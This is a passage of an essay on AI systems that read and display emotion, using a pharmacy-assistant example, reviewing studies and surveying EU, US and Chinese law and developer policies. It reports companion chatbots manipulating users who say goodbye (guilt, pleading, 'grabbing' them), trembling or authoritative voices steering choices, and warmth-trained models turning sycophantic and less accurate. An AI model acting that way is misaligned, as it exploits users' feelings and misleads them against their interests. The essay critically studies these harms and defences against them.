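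This calculation understates the value of a good question, because the answer can change what the agent does as well as how it looks. If the assistant asks the woman whether she has enough pills for today, it learns that she has none and can arrange an emergency supply, which makes the question worth asking even if the avatar shows no emotion. But *A* grows with repetition. The students on Crystal Island had to report their feelings at the start and end of every conversation, and a customer who only wants her parcel might soon stop answering such questions. The assistant should ask only when the answer could change what it does.

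## Can reading and showing emotion be used to manipulate people?

An agent can infer the right emotion, respond with a fitting display and still treat the person badly. Suppose the pharmacy's software correctly infers that the woman is frightened. The avatar looks concerned, softens its voice and tells her that customers in her position feel much safer on the $40 priority plan. The pharmacy is using her fear to sell her a plan that won't get her any pills today.

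### Adapting to a feeling or exploiting it

Shops, charities and friends all appeal to people's feelings, so a definition of manipulation has to exclude ordinary appeals. One workable definition is that an agent manipulates a person if it steers their choice through a feeling or weakness that gives them no good reason for that choice, and they would object if they understood how it was steering them.

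Many emotional appeals are not manipulative by this definition, because feelings are often relevant to a choice. If the assistant warns the woman that going without heart pills is dangerous, it may frighten her more, but the danger is real and is a good reason to ring her doctor. People can also agree to be steered, and then they have little reason to complain, as when a man asks a fitness app to make him feel guilty about skipped runs.

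Slowing down for a panicked customer is not manipulation either, because it helps her follow what the avatar tells her and doesn't push her towards a purchase. If the pharmacy explained why the avatar had slowed down, she would probably be grateful. But if the avatar used the same soothing voice to stop her asking for an emergency supply, it would be manipulating her, even though an observer who heard only the voice could not tell the difference.

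Suppose a man chats to the assistant every evening, and the software infers from his messages that he is lonely. When he tries to cancel his vitamin subscription, the avatar looks hurt and says it will miss their talks. This is manipulation, because loneliness is no reason to buy vitamins, and he would probably be angry to learn that the company uses this line only on lonely customers. But selling to a lonely person isn't always manipulative. If the assistant told him about a weekly lunch club and its price, his loneliness would be a good reason to be interested.

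The definition is harder to apply to someone who is deeply attached to an agent and says he doesn't mind its pleas. His approval is weak evidence if the pleas helped create the attachment. A better test is whether he would have accepted them before he started using the agent.

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort et al., 2026) uses a different test, taken from earlier research on "dark patterns". A dark pattern is an interface that distorts people's choices or information in ways that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not the designer intended it. This test suits auditors because they can apply it by examining the interface, without knowing the designer's motives. However, it would miss a care robot that feigns distress to make a patient take his medicine, because the patient benefits. He might still object to being tricked, and the robot's feigned distress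 doesn't give him a reason to take the medicine.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

The clearest evidence of manipulation through displayed emotion comes from AI companions, chatbots marketed as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four messages with the chatbot and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times per app and classified the replies.

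| App | Replies they judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The first five apps averaged 37.4%. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. Others demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13%, the chatbot acted as if it could stop the user from leaving, for example by "grabbing" them.

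Software wrote the user's side of every conversation, including these 1,200 goodbyes, which the paper's abstract describes as "real". The percentages therefore cover only how the apps reply when a polite newcomer says goodbye. In logs of real conversations, De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 11.5% of those with Flourish and 23.2% of those with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If users of the other five apps say goodbye at similar rates, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include a manipulative reply to a goodbye. The share would be higher among heavy users, because people said goodbye more often in longer conversations.

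Flourish shows that a companion app can let people leave without manipulating them. It focuses on wellbeing, belongs to a public benefit corporation (a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit) and sold no premium extras at the time. That fits the theory that commercial pressure produces manipulative replies, but one app is weak evidence. Chai carried advertisements, yet it had a lower rate of manipulative replies than Replika, which carried none.

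To measure the effect on users, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then send a farewell. After Jessie's reply, participants could leave or continue chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Extra seconds | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 | 0.23 |
| It wants to say one more thing | 98 | 3.60 |
| It grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.59 |
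| It complains that it got no answer | 55 | 1.46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 0.98 |
| It exists only for the user | 42 | 0.93 |

The paper reports that manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times, but the baseline was near zero, and the most effective reply kept people for only an extra 82 seconds. The choice of comparison also makes a large effect more likely, because a friendly goodbye closes a conversation while "one more thing" invites a response. A harmless question, such as whether to save a recipe, might also have delayed people.

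Even so, the reasons people stayed are troubling. Curiosity explained the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to send more messages after all five replies. Among a sample of those who wrote back, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it, some reassuring the chatbot. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect, but these people had talked to Jessie for only 15 minutes. Guilt may work better on someone who has talked to the same character for a year.

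Users' annoyance may not discourage companies from using the most effective tactic. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The average was 74 out of 100 after the arm-grabbing and 70 after the claim to exist only for the user, compared with 46 after a neutral reply. After "one more thing" it was 43, even though readers rated that reply as more manipulative than the neutral one.

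In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues went through five companion apps (Replika, Nomi, Paradot, HiWaifu and Linky) as a new customer would, buying subscriptions and recording what they saw. They also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them to stay and said it would miss them deeply. Replika's and Linky's characters asked them to explain themselves. HiWaifu's was mildly reproachful but walked away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of a blank face. One message per app cannot show how common such replies are, but three of the five fit the pattern De Freitas and colleagues found.

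Some of the apps also linked displayed emotion to payment. Replika's avatar stood in the background of the subscription page and looked pleased when the user bought something for it. Paradot promised paying customers a companion that was "smarter, more emotionally aware". Three apps gave the relationship a level that users could raise.

The researchers noted 61 places where an app gave its character emotions, hunger or other inner states, and only 15 where it claimed to understand the user's emotions. The count is rough because it depends on which screens they visited, but it matches the evidence on goodbyes. A chatbot can plead with a departing user just by recognising a farewell and displaying distress, without inferring what the user feels.

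### Emotional dependence

These tactics matter more when a person depends on the agent. De Freitas and colleagues describe users who reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic roleplay. Rauh and colleagues cite work by Kirk and colleagues in which chatbots designed to seek a relationship increased people's distress at separation. A company has a great deal of power over customers who would grieve for its product, even if it never uses manipulative language.

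The evidence is mixed on whether a voice deepens dependence. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. Voice initially seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice.

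People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, whichever version they had. The researchers did not control how much people used it, so heavy use may cause loneliness, lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or both.

### What a voice can add

A voice can also influence a single decision. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 36 young Chinese adults shop and look up information on a website with a synthetic Mandarin voice. The researchers varied the voice's style and strength and recorded what people chose, bought or believed.

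An authoritative voice had the largest effect. It raised the share of people who chose the product the researchers wanted to sell from 2.9% to 35.3%, and an exaggerated version raised it to 61.7%. The paper reports the rise to 61.7% as an increase of 2,027.6%, which is so large mostly because the starting share was tiny, about one choice in 35. Authority is a manner rather than an emotion, but the emotional voice also had a large effect. When people had to choose between pieces of information, it raised the share who picked a false one from 27.2% to 81.8%.

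The effect of the emotional voice depended on the task and on how strong the emotion was. The voice raised people's intention to buy from 3.12 to 3.76 on a seven-point scale, but most of that gain disappeared when the researchers exaggerated the emotion. In a task about the credibility of information, the emotional voice lowered trust from 4.41 to 3.47, and one participant said it made the information seem less objective.

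These figures need replication in a larger study. In the task with false information, the neutral voice's success rate ranged from 22.7% to 34.8% depending on which style the researchers compared it with, so chance or the choice of material alone shifted it by about 12 points.

A voice can also influence people by sounding weak. Across three studies in *Designing Vulnerable Conversational AI*, Efthymiou and Hildebrand (2022) found that people perceived an agent with a trembling artificial voice as more vulnerable, felt more concern and became more willing to donate to charity. In a large field experiment, trembling voices also drew more clicks on a charity's online advertisements.

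The tremble suggests a vulnerability that the software doesn't have, and it gives donors no information about what their money will do. A donor who would object to this has been manipulated, even if the charity deserves the money. Text can have a similar effect. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) reports that people were more willing to help a chatbot that expressed emotion, partly because they felt empathy for it.

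A pleasant voice may also make people less careful. In the University of Kansas's *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026), the business professor Andrew Chen describes a survey of 277 people who use voice assistants. Those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more, and those who enjoyed it more saw less security risk and were less inclined to stop using it. The survey found no direct link between humanlike design and perceived risk. It also can't establish the cause and effect implied by the headline, since people who already trust their assistant may be quicker to enjoy it and to call it humanlike. If Chen is right about which causes which, though, a company could make customers worry less about their data without making the data any safer.

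### Warmth and wrong answers

An agent can mislead people by being kind, even if nobody intends it to. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models on conversations whose replies they had rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the content. The warm models expressed more empathy and reassurance and used more informal language. The researchers then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

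The warm models were wrong more often, by an average of 7.43 percentage points. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which doesn't match this average.) The gap was 8.6 points on medical questions. The overall gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they felt sad, and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

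Warm models were also more sycophantic, meaning they tended to agree with the user's opinion even when it was wrong. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than that of the originals. If the pharmacy's customer wrote, "I'm so scared. I think I'll just take a double dose tomorrow," a warm model would be more likely to tell her that her plan sounds sensible, and she might be badly hurt.

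Ibrahim and colleagues suspected that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting one another, and that models learn both habits together. Their checks support a link between warmth and errors. When they trained three of the models on cold, direct replies instead, the error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warm replies were shorter, but a 6.99-point gap in error rates remained after controlling for length. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the increase in errors.

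The models date from 2024, and developers may since have learned to train for warmth without losing accuracy. Also, not every sycophantic answer is manipulation, since the model may not be steering the user towards anything. But a company that measures success by how much users like its agent could easily reward such answers without noticing.

### Does reading the emotion make an agent more persuasive?

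Most of this evidence concerns agents that *show* emotion. The goodbye messages, the Mandarin voices and the trembling voices did not depend on estimating what the person felt. In the warmth experiments, users stated their sadness, so the agents did not have to infer it.

To isolate the effect of reading emotion, researchers would need at least three versions of an agent that give the same facts and arguments. One would stay neutral. Another would fit its display to the emotion it inferred in the user. A third would show the same displays but match them to a different user's emotions. If people found the fitted version more persuasive than the mismatched one, that would suggest that reading the user's emotion adds to an agent's persuasiveness. None of these studies made that comparison, so their results don't show how much it adds, if at all.

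Reading a listener's emotions may help an AI persuade them. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which personal information about the listener made AI dialogue more persuasive, and an emotion is personal information. Companies are also interested in reading emotion. MediaPost's *Meta Patent Tracks Emotions, Could Impact Ads* (2026) describes a device that would record a person's speech and analyse the words, tone, pace, pauses and breathing. The patent does not show that Meta uses such a device.

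But AI is already persuasive, and there is no proof that reading emotion contributes to this. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) compared open and hidden persuasion among 3,160 people. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinion on an economic policy by 21 percentage points. A chatbot that covertly argued against people's views whenever the subject came up moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 point over eight weeks.

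So hidden influence isn't always strong. That is reassuring about political opinions, but it may not hold when someone is deciding whether to close an app or cancel a subscription, where a minute's hesitation can be enough to change the decision. Neither result separates the effect of the arguments from the effect of reading the listener's feelings.

Inaccurate estimates may also limit how much a manipulator can gain from them. Suppose an ordinary sales message persuades 15% of customers. A message that plays on loneliness persuades 30% of lonely customers but only 5% of the rest, who find it creepy. If *p* is the probability that a customer labelled lonely really is, switching to the lonely message changes sales among labelled customers by

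15*p* − 10(1 − *p*) percentage points

The company gains by targeting people only if *p* is above 0.4. Language models' precision averaged 0.38 when measured against authors' own emotion labels, and at that level the company would lose half a point by targeting people.

This protection is fragile, because a slightly better system would make the targeting profitable, and people often tell a companion app exactly how they feel. A company can also test many messages and keep whichever sells best, without inferring anyone's emotion. It might then find a message that works on lonely people without knowing why it works.

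### The case for responding to feelings

Agents should still pay attention to emotion. An assistant does not show a panicked customer more respect by speaking to her exactly as it speaks to a bored one. De Freitas and colleagues, who document the manipulative goodbyes, also cite their own earlier finding that AI companions relieve loneliness, partly by making people feel heard.

Emotional responsiveness seems especially useful when something has gone wrong. In *No Hard Feelings*, Efthymiou, Mari and colleagues (2026) had 394 people phone a bank's voice assistant about a missing $500 transfer. One version detected emotion in the caller's voice and responded with supportive words and an adjusted tone, while the other was polite but did not acknowledge feelings. For half the callers, the assistant repeatedly misunderstood what they said before solving the problem.

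When the call went smoothly, the empathic and unempathic versions of the assistant did about equally well. When the assistant kept misunderstanding, callers rated their satisfaction at 4.34 with the empathic version and 3.36 with the unempathic one, and reported less verbal aggression with the empathic version (3.79 against 4.22). Software that measured emotion in callers' voices detected rising anger only among those with the unempathic version.

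This is the best-measured benefit for a case like the pharmacy's, but the assistant and the anger-measuring software both came from Hume AI, where one of the researchers works. The empathic version differed in its words, its tone and its use of the caller's emotion, so sympathetic phrases alone might have produced the benefit. Also, none of the callers had really lost $500.

The result also shows that helpful sympathy can be close to manipulation. The assistant caused the trouble, and its sympathy made people more satisfied with bad service. That was fair here because the assistant went on to solve their problem. If a bank used the same voice to calm customers whose money it never found, their higher satisfaction would measure how well the bank had manipulated them.

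### What protects people?

The simplest protection is to tell people they are talking to software. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, Fan and Liu (2025) tested such a label on 53 people in China. Everyone heard emotional voice clips from both human and synthetic speakers, but they told one group that all the speakers were human and the other that all were AI. Those who believed the voices were human trusted them more, by 1.16 points on a seven-point scale, and said they were more willing to donate and follow advice.

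A label can therefore weaken an emotional appeal from a machine that people would otherwise take for a person. It is less likely to help people who already know they are talking to a machine, such as users of companion apps or the people who politely reassured the chatbot Jessie. A label also reduces trust in every emotional voice, including one that gives an honest warning.

Recognising a tactic may not be enough to resist it. In the Mandarin study, participants could identify the voice styles 76% of the time when asked afterwards, yet the voices had influenced their choices. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four people noticed that a chatbot was promoting a sponsored product, and a clear "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the promotion's effect.

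Their own defence is a cartoon dog that sits beside the conversation and barks when a separate program detects a manipulative reply. They tested it on 150 people, who used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation. At ten points, the chatbot followed instructions to use a dark pattern. It might flatter the user, claim to remember the smell of fresh bread, or warmly describe a hotel that cost more and had worse reviews than the alternative.

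People without any help followed the chatbot's suggestion 71.7% of the time. This fell to 53.7% with a barking dog and a short prompt that they could dismiss. When they had to write a reply to the dog before continuing, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from the rate without help. Briefing people about dark patterns beforehand did not significantly help either, even when they practised by writing a manipulative message themselves. The researchers had expected the dog that demanded a reply to work best, but the extra effort may have irritated people or broken their concentration.

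The dog changed people's behavior but did not make them noticeably better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a dark pattern. Overall, participants flagged 4% of the flattering messages and followed the suggestions in 77% of them. They flagged messages that claimed human feelings or memories more often, at 14%, but still followed 73% of the suggestions in those messages.

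An 18-point drop is encouraging for such a light intervention. But each group had only about 30 people, and a session with two tasks can't show whether people would start to ignore the barking after a month. Some of the suggestions may also have been good, since a compliment doesn't make the advice that follows it wrong. If the warning makes people reject good and bad advice alike, it protects them less than the figure suggests. The test included flattery and humanlike claims but no guilt or pleading, so we don't know whether the dog could help someone leave a companion app.

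Companies can do more than their users to prevent manipulation, whether or not the law requires it. A companion app can say goodbye when the user does, as Flourish did. The pharmacy could use the emotion estimate to set the avatar's pace and tone but withhold it from any program that chooses offers, sets prices or handles cancellations. An auditor could check this by swapping one customer's estimate for another's and seeing whether the offers change. This check would be much harder with a native audio model, which may have no separate estimate to swap.

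## What do laws and developers' own rules require?

If the pharmacy had customers in the European Union, the EU's rules on emotion recognition would apply to inferring the woman's anger from her voice in a telephone call, but largely not to inferring it from her typed complaint.

### Three agents under the EU's definition

The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face, voice or way of walking. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), software that infers emotion from how someone types uses biometric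 data, but software that infers it from the content of written text does not.

A chat agent that uses only the words of typed messages therefore falls outside the definition, but the definition would cover it if the pharmacy adopted Picard's idea of measuring typing rhythm and pressure.

A voice agent that infers emotion only from a transcript is probably outside too, because it processes the caller's voice only to find out what she said. The answer would change if the pharmacy added the written descriptions of volume, pitch and pace that Hu and Choi tested, because those describe her voice. It might also change if the transcript marked her sobs.

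A native audio agent is the hardest to classify because the definition depends on what the system is for, and such a model can respond to a tremble in the voice without producing any emotion label. The guidelines exclude detecting an obvious expression, such as a raised voice or a whisper, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. An agent that whispers back to someone who whispers may be outside the definition, while one that treats a raised voice as anger is inside it. A company that turned on Google's affective dialog setting could hardly deny that its agent was meant to infer emotion, since the setting exists to adapt replies to the user's expression and tone.

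The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) do not treat language-based AI companions as high-risk in general, but a companion meant to infer emotions from voice or video calls may be high-risk.

The rules on emotion recognition therefore cover a caller's sigh but not a long account of a divorce typed to a companion app, even though the typed account reveals far more. The best defence of this distinction is that people choose their words but often can't control their voice or face. That is a good reason to protect voices, but it only weakly supports excluding typed accounts.

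### The ban at work and at school

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but in its guidelines the European Commission limits the ban to systems that infer emotions from such data, to match the Act's other rules on emotion. On this reading, an employer that scanned staff emails for signs of anger would not break the ban. The guidelines are not binding, however, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the ban more broadly.

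A call centre can't use voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban doesn't cover tracking its customers' anger. If the pharmacy analysed recordings of its calls, it would need to leave out the staff's side. The guidelines allow emotion recognition for staff training if the results never affect anyone's assessment or promotion. A student may choose a language app that infers her emotions, but her school can't require her to use it.

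The medical and safety exception is narrow. An employer may use emotion recognition to assist an autistic employee, but not to look for burnout or depression, even in order to help. It may measure anxiety in someone who operates dangerous machinery, but may not use the results to judge that person's work.

### The bans on manipulation

Two other bans do not depend on biometric data, so they cover typed chat as well. One prohibits subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

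The significant harm requirement probably excludes many of the tactics researchers have documented. A companion app does little damage if it pleads with a departing user and gains another minute of conversation. The same is true of an avatar that looks hurt when a lonely man cancels his vitamins. Loneliness isn't a listed vulnerability, although the man's age or disability might qualify. The case against the pharmacy would be much stronger if its avatar soothed the frightened woman into not asking for heart pills, because she could die.

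Some practices that cause smaller harms may break consumer protection law instead. The rules on emotion recognition do not cover a companion agent that pleads with the user, because it can plead without inferring any emotion.

### What applies now and what comes later

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, as reported in Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but left the existing bans in force. The table combines dates from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) and the Commission's guidelines.

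| EU rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on manipulation and on inferring emotions at work and school | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of synthetic speech, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a company using an emotion recognition system must inform everyone exposed to it, including children, no later than their first exposure. It can do so in writing, aloud or with an icon, and the AI Act doesn't require it to give its reasons. The duty also covers recordings that the company analyses later. If a use is otherwise unlawful, informing people does not change that.

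If the pharmacy's telephone agent inferred emotion from voices, it would therefore have to tell callers. Its chat agent would have to make clear that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious, but the AI Act would not require it to say that it infers emotion from customers' words. Most customers would probably want to know in both cases.

Most emotion recognition that the Act does not ban is high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 give an example much like the pharmacy, in which a call centre analyses the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices to decide when to pass an angry caller to a human. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as human oversight. Some systems on the high-risk list can be exempt from these requirements, but not if they profile people, which means automatically evaluating someone's personal characteristics or behaviour. Software that estimates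 an individual caller's mood probably profiles that caller.

The delay was partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. European Parliament Research reports that the first, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Until December 2027, a European company can use emotion recognition on its customers' voices without meeting the high-risk requirements, but it must already tell customers that it is doing so.

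### Data protection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, fills part of the gap that the AI Act leaves for text. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including "anger, 0.7" in the woman's customer record, even if the estimate is wrong. The pharmacy needs a legal basis for making the estimate, must tell her what it uses the data for, and must generally give her a copy if she asks. She can also demand that it correct inaccurate data, such as a record that she "was angry". A record that software estimated a 70% chance of anger would be accurate, though it could still mislead the staff who read it.

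The GDPR gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including data about health and biometric data used to identify someone, but emotion is not one of them. The AI Act defines biometric data more broadly, since the data need not allow anyone to identify the person. Analysing a caller's voice for anger can therefore involve biometric data under the AI Act without triggering the GDPR's extra protection. But some estimates of emotion are also information about health. An estimate that a caller is annoyed is not, but an estimate that they are suicidal almost certainly is. An estimate that they are frightened comes close when a pharmacy stores it with an order for heart pills.

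Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the AI Act does not ban may still be unlawful under the GDPR. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints under the GDPR for using software that analysed recorded customer calls for signs of emotion, partly because the bank had not properly informed its customers. The bank used the results for a fairly benign purpose, deciding which dissatisfied customers to call back.

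### Companion chatbots in New York and California

*New York Senate Bill S3008C*, enacted in May 2025, defines "emotional recognition algorithms" as AI that interprets emotional signals in text, audio or video. The law does not restrict these algorithms and mentions them only as one of the technologies that an AI companion may use.

To count as a companion, a system must simulate a sustained human relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems that a business uses solely for customer service. The pharmacy's assistant would normally be exempt, but this would be doubtful if the company encouraged the lonely man to chat with it every evening.

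A companion's operator must make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm, and must refer that user to a crisis service. The operator must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if the conversation continues. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go to a suicide prevention fund.

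*California SB 243* (2025) requires chatbot operators to tell most users that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person might take it for a human. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, and must remind them at least every three hours if the conversation continues. Operators must also have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal or self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. To make these referrals, an operator has to detect when users express such thoughts, though the law does not use the word "detect" for this duty.

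New York's law took effect in November 2025, and most of California's took effect on 1 January 2026. Bass, Berry & Sims write that California's law requires operators to report each year, starting on 1 July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made. These reports must not include users' personal information, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains. California also allows private lawsuits, whereas only the attorney general can enforce New York's law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

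Neither duty requires a general estimate of the user's emotions. An operator has to notice when someone *expresses* suicidal thoughts, which is narrower and easier than detecting despair in someone who writes "I'm fine". It can still be hard, because "I won't be a problem for much longer" could come from a suicidal user or from someone about to change jobs.

### China's measures

China has gone further towards regulating emotional dependence. In the last days of 2025, it published draft rules for what it called anthropomorphic interactive AI, products that communicate and think in humanlike ways and interact emotionally with people. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described the draft as moving beyond controlling content towards preventing addiction and psychological harm. It was unclear whether the draft covered only companion chatbots or nearly all chatbots.

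The draft would have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. This duty is much broader than New York's, since a user can be dependent without saying so.

Five Chinese government bodies published the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users among the risks that prompted them. Providers can be liable for breaking the rules, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. The draft's duty to assess emotions may have changed in the final measures, and only the final wording binds companies.

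### What developers say in their own documents

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred customers from using its services to infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The exceptions follow the AI Act, but the Commission reads the Act's ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, and OpenAI's policy had no such limit. An employer who used an OpenAI model to look for anger in staff emails could therefore break the company's terms without breaking the EU ban as the Commission reads it.

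OpenAI had discussed emotional reliance earlier, in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a document on the model's risks. During early testing, some users had spoken to the model as if they had a bond with it, saying, for example, "This is our last day together." The company suggested that such relationships might help lonely people but might also reduce their contact with others. In October 2025, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests. It also estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that a similar share showed signs of heightened attachment to the chatbot.

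Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. It allows Claude to give emotional support while caring that the person has other support, and it distinguishes reliance a person would endorse on reflection from reliance they would not. Claude may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. This standard is close to the definition of manipulation used for the pharmacy's $40 plan. In December 2025, the company described a separate program that scans conversations in the Claude app for signs of suicide risk and displays links to crisis services.

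Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, barred people from using personal data or biometrics without legally required consent. A developer who turns on affective dialog therefore has to work out what consent the law requires where its callers live.

Such policies can change faster than laws, and a company can enforce them by cutting off a customer. But outsiders usually can't check whether it does. A behaviour specification is even weaker protection, because it describes what the developer wants from its model, and the model may behave differently.

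### Should an agent have to notice distress?

For typed conversations, there is little direct conflict between rules that restrict emotion inference and rules that require companies to notice people in danger. In New York and California, an operator can look for explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts, and the EU's ban on emotion inference does not prevent it from doing the same in the EU.

The conflict is greater for voice. In the experiment by Bartelds and colleagues, the caller was crying but insisted that nothing was wrong, so an agent that used only her words would have missed her distress. In the EU, a company that used her voice to detect it would be operating an emotion recognition system. This would be lawful if the company informed her and complied with data protection law, and from December 2027 it would probably also have to meet the high-risk requirements. An employer who offered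 the same service to staff would risk breaking the ban on emotion recognition at work, since the exception doesn't cover detecting depression.

One argument for restricting emotion recognition is that it can be inaccurate. The AI Act's preamble notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that one person may not always express an emotion in the same way. Another argument is the imbalance of power, since workers and students can't easily refuse monitoring. Workers who know that software is monitoring them for sadness may also hide it and become harder to help. A Fudan University publication raises a related concern that companion agents that recognise emotional needs draw out more disclosure, which companies can then exploit commercially.

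People already tell chatbots about wanting to die. The company's software processes those words to reply, so ignoring them adds little privacy. A chatbot that cheerfully changes the subject may also leave the person feeling that nobody would care.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the agent does next. Suppose OpenAI's figure of 0.15% is right, and a detector catches 90% of users with suicidal intent but also flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 999, so about 12% of the alerts would be right. By the rule for deciding when to show an emotion, acting on an alert is worthwhile only if the harm from a false alarm is less than about 0.14 times the benefit of a correct alert. Showing a crisis number easily passes this test. Calling the police might not, because an unexpected visit can frighten or endanger someone who was never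 suicidal.

This is a good argument for the narrow duty in New York and California to make a referral rather than an emergency call. It is weaker for the broad duty in China's draft, because extreme emotion and dependence are harder to define and a wrong intervention could cut a lonely person off from something that helps them.

A company that must detect users' distress also creates sensitive records about them. The GDPR allows a company to use health data without consent to protect someone's life, but only if that person is unable to consent, and most people typing to a chatbot can. A company would usually do better to ask for permission when the user signs up. It could also bar its sales and advertising programs from using the distress alert, then delete the alert after making the referral and keep only a count. California's reports contain numbers but no personal information, so a regulator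 can check on referrals without learning who needed them.

The duty is too narrow to cover the woman at the pharmacy. "I guess I'll just go without" may be the most dangerous sentence in the conversation, but she is not expressing a wish to harm herself, and New York's law exempts ordinary customer service agents anyway. The pharmacy itself would have to decide that the assistant should ask whether she has enough pills.
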